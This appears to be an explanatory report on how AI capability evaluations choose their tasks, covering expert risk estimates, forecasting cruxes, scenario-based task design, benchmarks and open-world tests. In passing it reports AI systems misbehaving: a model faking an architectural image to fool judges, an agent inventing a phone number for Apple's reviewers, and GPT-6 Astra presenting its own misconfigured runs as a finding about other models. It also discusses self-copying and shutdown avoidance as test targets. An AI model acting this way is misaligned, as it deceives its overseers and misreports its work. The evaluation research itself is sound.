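The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts used the IDEA protocol to make estimates for one of the nine attack models, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert was asked for up to 50 estimates per round, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight attacks, the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts.

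To check this shortcut, they also had the language model make estimates for the ransomware attack. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI multiplied the total damage was more than ten times the language model's. Such gaps arise easily when estimates are multiplied, since four factors that are each 1.8 times too high give a total more than ten times too high.

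The human experts also disagreed more about quantities as the assumed AI became more capable, and a few very high estimates pulled the average above the middle half of the estimates. So the maps from score to risk are least certain for the advanced models that regulators worry about most. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet compared them with real attacks.

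Comparisons within a model may be more useful. In the ransomware model, estimated damage depended much more on scores on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, than on Cybench. The experts may have found the more realistic tasks more informative, although the BountyBench tasks were also harder. On this evidence, an evaluator with money for one new test could reasonably choose a more realistic one.

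A reader of SaferAI's summary proposed skipping the steps and asking experts directly how much damage a model would do. The reader pointed out that attacks might multiply once they became profitable and that defenders would respond. Experts could allow for both effects in a single overall estimate, but SaferAI's formula treats its factors as independent and assumes that defenses stay the same. The project's researchers replied that narrow questions are easier for experts and make them less likely to imagine different scenarios. They had not compared the two methods but hoped to use both.

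The steps are worth keeping for choosing tasks even if direct estimates turn out to be more accurate, because evaluators can't tell from a direct estimate which capability to test. A direct estimate could still serve as a check, since a large difference between it and the product of the step estimates would suggest that the steps leave something out.

### An evaluation that would close 5% of a disagreement

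Evaluators might also look for a test that settles the wider argument about AI risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its adversarial collaboration between skeptics and people worried about AI. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people from each side read, discussed and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

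The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best that would resolve by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration of such capabilities. The worried participants would be somewhat reassured if several more years passed without one. Progress in many other AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes.

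Even so, the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. A hypothetical example shows how the figure can be so small. A worried forecaster gives an 80% chance that evaluators will find the capabilities by 2030, and a skeptic gives 30%.

| | Worried forecaster | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 |
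| If evaluators find the capabilities | 26% | 0.25% | 25.75 |
| If they don't | 21% | 0.04% | 20.96 |

If the true chance is halfway between the two estimates, at 55%, the expected gap is 23.6 points, about 5% smaller than before. A positive result more than doubles the skeptic's forecast but slightly widens the gap, because the worried forecaster had mostly expected it. Only a negative result brings the two closer in percentage points, and only if both believe that the evaluators would have found the capabilities if they existed. The model therefore needs good tools and enough attempts.

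Because a 5% effect is small, evaluators should use several tasks. Ten independent questions that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would together close about 40% of the original gap. Ten similar tests would achieve much less because real questions overlap. For example, a model that can avoid shutdown is probably also good at related tasks. As in the conditional trees study, the two groups also had different concerns, so evaluators should draw tasks from both groups' scenarios. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

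Evaluators should also judge a task by how well it informs the near-term decision it was written for. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and 20% could still agree in advance that a developer must contain any model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. A test for those capabilities would determine whether the developer has to contain the model, even if it left both forecasts for 2100 almost unchanged.

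## Checking whether scenario-derived tasks measure the right things

Evaluators who derive tasks from a scenario can do each step well and still test the wrong ability, because the tasks depend on which scenario the panel chose. If the panel prefers dramatic futures, its tests will neglect mundane ones. The tasks will also reflect any mistaken beliefs the panel holds, and they will omit any ability that nobody on the panel imagined.

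### Twelve attacks and three natural disasters

US emergency planners ran into the first of these problems in the 2000s. They wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to derive a Target Capabilities List of what the country should be able to do in a disaster. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 scenarios were terrorism-related and that this skewed the list toward such threats. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Wildfires, tornadoes and ordinary river floods had no scenario of their own, although they strike the United States every year.

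The count shows that the planners started from a lopsided sample, but it doesn't measure how much this weakened their preparations. A city that prepares for a bomb also acquires ambulances, shelters and radios that are useful in a flood. The skew does the most harm for capabilities that are useful in only one kind of disaster, such as anthrax detection.

AI evaluators could easily repeat this pattern. Most of the scenarios behind developers' thresholds involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes control. People tend to overestimate the probability of detailed stories, so a panel that spends a day discussing an engineered epidemic may come to think it more likely. The same panel would find little to discuss in a scenario where AI agents make small errors in benefit claims for years and nobody checks.

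### Errors that a passing score can't reveal

Suppose a panel believes that novices can't grow a virus because they lack knowledge. It writes a scenario in which AI supplies the knowledge, names knowledge as the limiting step, and sets a written exam. When a model passes, the panel concludes that the danger has risen. But the exam couldn't have revealed that the panel's belief was wrong, because the scenario, the task and the pass mark were all based on that belief. In the biosecurity work, evidence against the belief came from a real laboratory, where novices with AI did no better than those without it.

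A panel can choose the right kind of disaster and still get the decisive detail wrong. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

Abilities that nobody imagined are a harder problem, because there is no task to check. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Tasks built from scenarios about ransomware or malware would not have tested for this. That week the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #197*, warned readers that AI would gain abilities they had not considered, and that anyone who assumes AI can do only what is on a list is reasoning from a bad premise. Even a familiar ability like codebreaking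 can go untested if the scenarios in use leave it out.

### Choosing tasks without scenarios

These objections count for less because other ways of choosing tasks don't avoid them either. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, began its project on AI and skills with existing tests for people. It asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in exams such as its Survey of Adult Skills, as Baret, Révai and colleagues describe. The OECD later added occupational tests and tasks. It chose human tests because benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks and often don't allow a comparison with people.

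In a 2016 pilot, the experts met for two days to go through 113 questions. Later studies mostly used a modified Delphi method, with a three-hour online discussion after the first survey. The organizers then invited the experts to revise their ratings. None of them did, although they had often said during the discussion how they would change an answer. The survey averages therefore included ratings that the experts no longer agreed with, and the project had to supplement the numbers with an account of the discussion.

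Human exams also leave out skills that nearly everyone has, such as noticing that an instruction makes no sense, and AI may lack those skills. A rating is only an opinion about what AI can do, and Baret and colleagues note that sometimes only one or a few experts know of a system that can perform a given task. Evaluators who have access to a model can run the test instead of relying on ratings.

Another approach is to sample tasks from the work people already do. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists about 20,000 activities from more than 900 occupations, so a researcher can draw from it without imagining a future scenario. But many entries combine several activities, so it can be hard to say which part AI would do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a more specialized list of over sixty AI research tasks in six categories, though Ho acknowledges that some may be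 missing.

Using lists of this kind assumes that common work is important work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose domains by O*NET or by share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven across the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 14 specialized partners in fields such as chip design, biology and self-improving AI, and it deliberately omits government and real estate. But deciding where AI will matter most also requires assumptions about the future. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) makes such assumptions explicit by starting with the questions its author thinks will govern AI's impact and then looking for benchmarks that bear on them.

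The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects that professionals had been paid to complete, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main measure as the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. The organizers also tried AI judges, which gave one AI model a score almost three times too high. That model had used an image generator to fake an attractive view of a building, and a judge had to open the flawed 3D model to discover this.

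Freelance projects are jobs that a client can give to a stranger, so the index misses work that depends on knowing an organization and its people. It has a larger gap for safety, because a sample of legitimate freelance work will contain few tasks that resemble a ransomware attack.

Language models can also write the tasks. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into ten areas and 78 capabilities, then write and check 8,529 problems. The results showed differences between models that an overall score would have placed close together. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was slightly better at geometry and probability, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at linear algebra.

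Their method can also choose what to test next. It places each capability on a map where similar ones lie close together, uses the scores so far to predict the model's score at every point, and picks a capability where the prediction is most uncertain. This is value of information again, applied to thousands of tasks that take little effort instead of a few questions that take a lot.

Because o4-mini wrote the problems, solved them and checked the solutions, a mistake it makes consistently could end up in the answer key. Afkanpour and colleagues inspected the output by hand and found strong agreement with human labels. Still, a model's list of capabilities will omit any it cannot name. Carro and colleagues advise against having a model judge others from its own family, because it may be biased toward their output, and similar caution makes sense when a model writes the tests. Mathematics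 is also an easy case, since most problems have one right answer.

The most open approach is to give an AI agent a long, messy real-world job and examine what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation and started a project, CRUX, to run them regularly. They choose a job that benchmarks leave out, let people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and study the agent's logs instead of computing a score.

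In the first CRUX test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant writing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing Apple's review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Of the $1,000 cost, $25 was spent on development and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

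Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because agents might soon flood app stores with submissions. A scenario panel could overlook such a mundane risk. However, one success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time would still succeed about once in 20 tries. Open-world evaluations can therefore show that something is possible, but they are poor at ranking models, and different teams' results may not be comparable.

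### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

The choice of tasks would matter less if all reasonable sets of tasks gave similar results. Epoch AI checked this by giving models work that its own staff do. The first round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data center research and experiment design. Each of six models received about the context a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

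*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI applies to employees. The researchers count this as a failure, because a manager would reject or revise such work and because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

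Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

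Other sets of tasks rank the same two models differently. The comparisons with the two general indices come from Zvi's *AI #195*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

| Set of tasks | Higher score |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About equal |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Fable 5.2, by 3 points |
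| Epoch AI's own work | Fable 5.2, by 17 points |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 5.5 points |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The points are on different scales, and some of the comparisons are uneven. On Agents' Last Exam, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the organizers excluded nine on which a substitute model was used. Chance also matters in a test as small as Epoch AI's. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. Chance could then plausibly explain a gap of 5 points but would be unlikely to explain one of 17.

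An index can also hide large differences between the scores it averages. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on its software version. A buyer who wanted a model for programming and read only the overall score would have picked the wrong one.

Epoch AI's results offer some support for scenarios too. The models failed most clearly at choosing and interpreting research, and a panel working back from "AI does most AI research" could have identified the same abilities. But Epoch AI found the weakness without a scenario, by watching models do a job its staff understood. Its work is also unusual, so a hospital or a law firm might rank the models in the opposite order.

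### Repairing a set of scenarios

Scenarios, like every method, have blind spots, and evaluators need to know whether they can correct them with reasonable effort. To keep a few dramatic stories from dominating, Mengesha and colleagues choose three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether the harm is intended, and write a scenario for every combination. This gives eight scenarios for each of four kinds of threat. However, when more than one candidate fits a combination, they choose the more severe one, and they admit that most of their scenarios suit a world of fast AI progress. Their scenarios therefore vary across the chosen features but are still biased toward catastrophe.

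Adding scenarios without a catastrophe would help correct this. Such a scenario might describe agents handling a company's invoices, or AI speeding up drug research while safeguards hold. Comparing these with the catastrophic scenarios also shows which test results are informative. If a model needs to be an excellent programmer in both the disastrous and the harmless future, officials can't tell from a high programming score which of the two is coming.

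Independent panels are the natural remedy for shared assumptions, provided that their members really do think differently. Suppose each panel has a 40% chance of overlooking an important scenario. If their oversights are independent, the chance that three panels all miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the whole field has a blind spot there, and that otherwise each panel misses the scenario one time in seven. Each panel's chance is still 40%, but the chance that all three miss it is

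0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ ≈ 30%.

Two more panels of AI safety researchers might therefore add very little. Skeptics, hospital managers, fraud investigators and people who run old computer systems would be more likely to notice something new. The panels should also work separately until each has written its tasks, for the same reason that experts should make their own estimates before discussing them.

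Expert panels can't list abilities they haven't imagined, so evaluators should also draw some tasks at random from a broad pool, without using a scenario. If an unexpected ability would show up in 2% of the pool's tasks, 50 random tasks have a 64% chance of including at least one that reveals it (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and 150 tasks have a 95% chance. The pool still limits what evaluators can find. Tasks from human jobs won't reveal an ability that no human has, which is a good reason to include a few open-world evaluations and have people read the logs for unexpected behavior.

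### Finding gaps and duplicates in a table

Evaluators can check the whole set of tasks by making a table of scenarios against capabilities. In this invented example, each letter is a task, a dash means the scenario doesn't depend on the capability, and "gap" means it does but nobody has written a task for it.

| Scenario | Programming in large systems | Breaking into computers | Judging research results | Noticing its own mistakes |
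|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | A | – | B | gap |
| Criminals use AI for ransomware | – | C | – | – |
| A model copies itself and avoids shutdown | A | C, D | – | gap |
| Agents handle a company's invoices | – | – | – | gap |

Three of the four scenarios require a model to notice its own mistakes, but none of the tasks test this ability. It is the only ability on the list that the invoice scenario requires, so a panel that hadn't written that scenario could more easily have treated the ability as a minor detail.

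Task A appears twice because one test serves two scenarios, which saves money. Tasks C and D, however, may duplicate each other. Suppose each is an exercise in breaking into a practice network, written by a different panel. If 19 of 20 models get the same result on both, D adds almost no information, and the evaluators could spend its budget on the gap. But they should keep both if the remaining model's result would change a decision.

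A row of only dashes would also deserve attention. Mengesha and colleagues built a similar table of what governments can do in a crisis, and found one scenario in which none of the capabilities they rated was indispensable. They took this to mean either that their list was incomplete or that the scenario wasn't really an emergency. In a table of AI tests, such a row could mean that the harm depends on how widely people use AI rather than on what a model can do.

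Filling in such a table takes time. With 32 scenarios and 65 capabilities, their full table would have had more than 2,000 cells, and they rated only 13 of the capabilities because they lacked the person-hours to do more. The table can also show gaps only among the scenarios and capabilities that somebody thought to include.

### The test that would decide the matter

The dispute is about prediction, so an experiment could settle much of it. The question is which set of tasks, fixed in advance, better predicts how models later perform or what harm they do. A fair version would run as follows:

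1. Two teams receive the same budget. One derives 30 tasks from scenarios, and the other draws 30 from records of real work.
2. A third group, with no stake in either set, chooses the outcomes to predict. These could include the share of new projects that clients accept, and how much AI helps people in controlled trials of hacking or laboratory work.
3. The teams lock their tasks and grading rules before developers release the next models.
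4. Each new model takes both tests, and each team uses its scores to predict the outcomes before anyone measures them.
5. The third group compares the errors of the two sets with those of a general benchmark index.

Epoch AI has tried something like this on a very small scale. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher set tasks from their own job and gave dated probabilities that AI would complete them. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, which the researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Anyone can score such forecasts. Evaluators would also have to keep tasks in the set after models master them. Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task from its later test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. That is sensible for finding current weaknesses, but it would make progress look slower in a comparison over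 time.

Which set of tasks predicts better could easily depend on the outcomes chosen. Tasks from real work should predict performance on similar work, and tasks from a hacking scenario should predict success at hacking. Evaluators would learn most by testing each set against the other's outcomes, such as whether the scenario tasks also predict performance on ordinary work. The benchmark index is necessary because better models tend to do better at everything, so either set might predict well merely by measuring general ability.

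Counts of real incidents alone would be a poor way to check a test. If a test correctly identifies a danger and the developer improves its safeguards in response, the harm may never happen, and the result will look like a false alarm. Controlled trials avoid this problem because researchers can measure what a model makes possible before safeguards take effect.

The experiment would also need many outcomes, since there are few frontier models to test. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.8 between test scores and an outcome has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.94. A rival set of tasks with a true correlation of 0.6 could easily show a higher correlation by chance.
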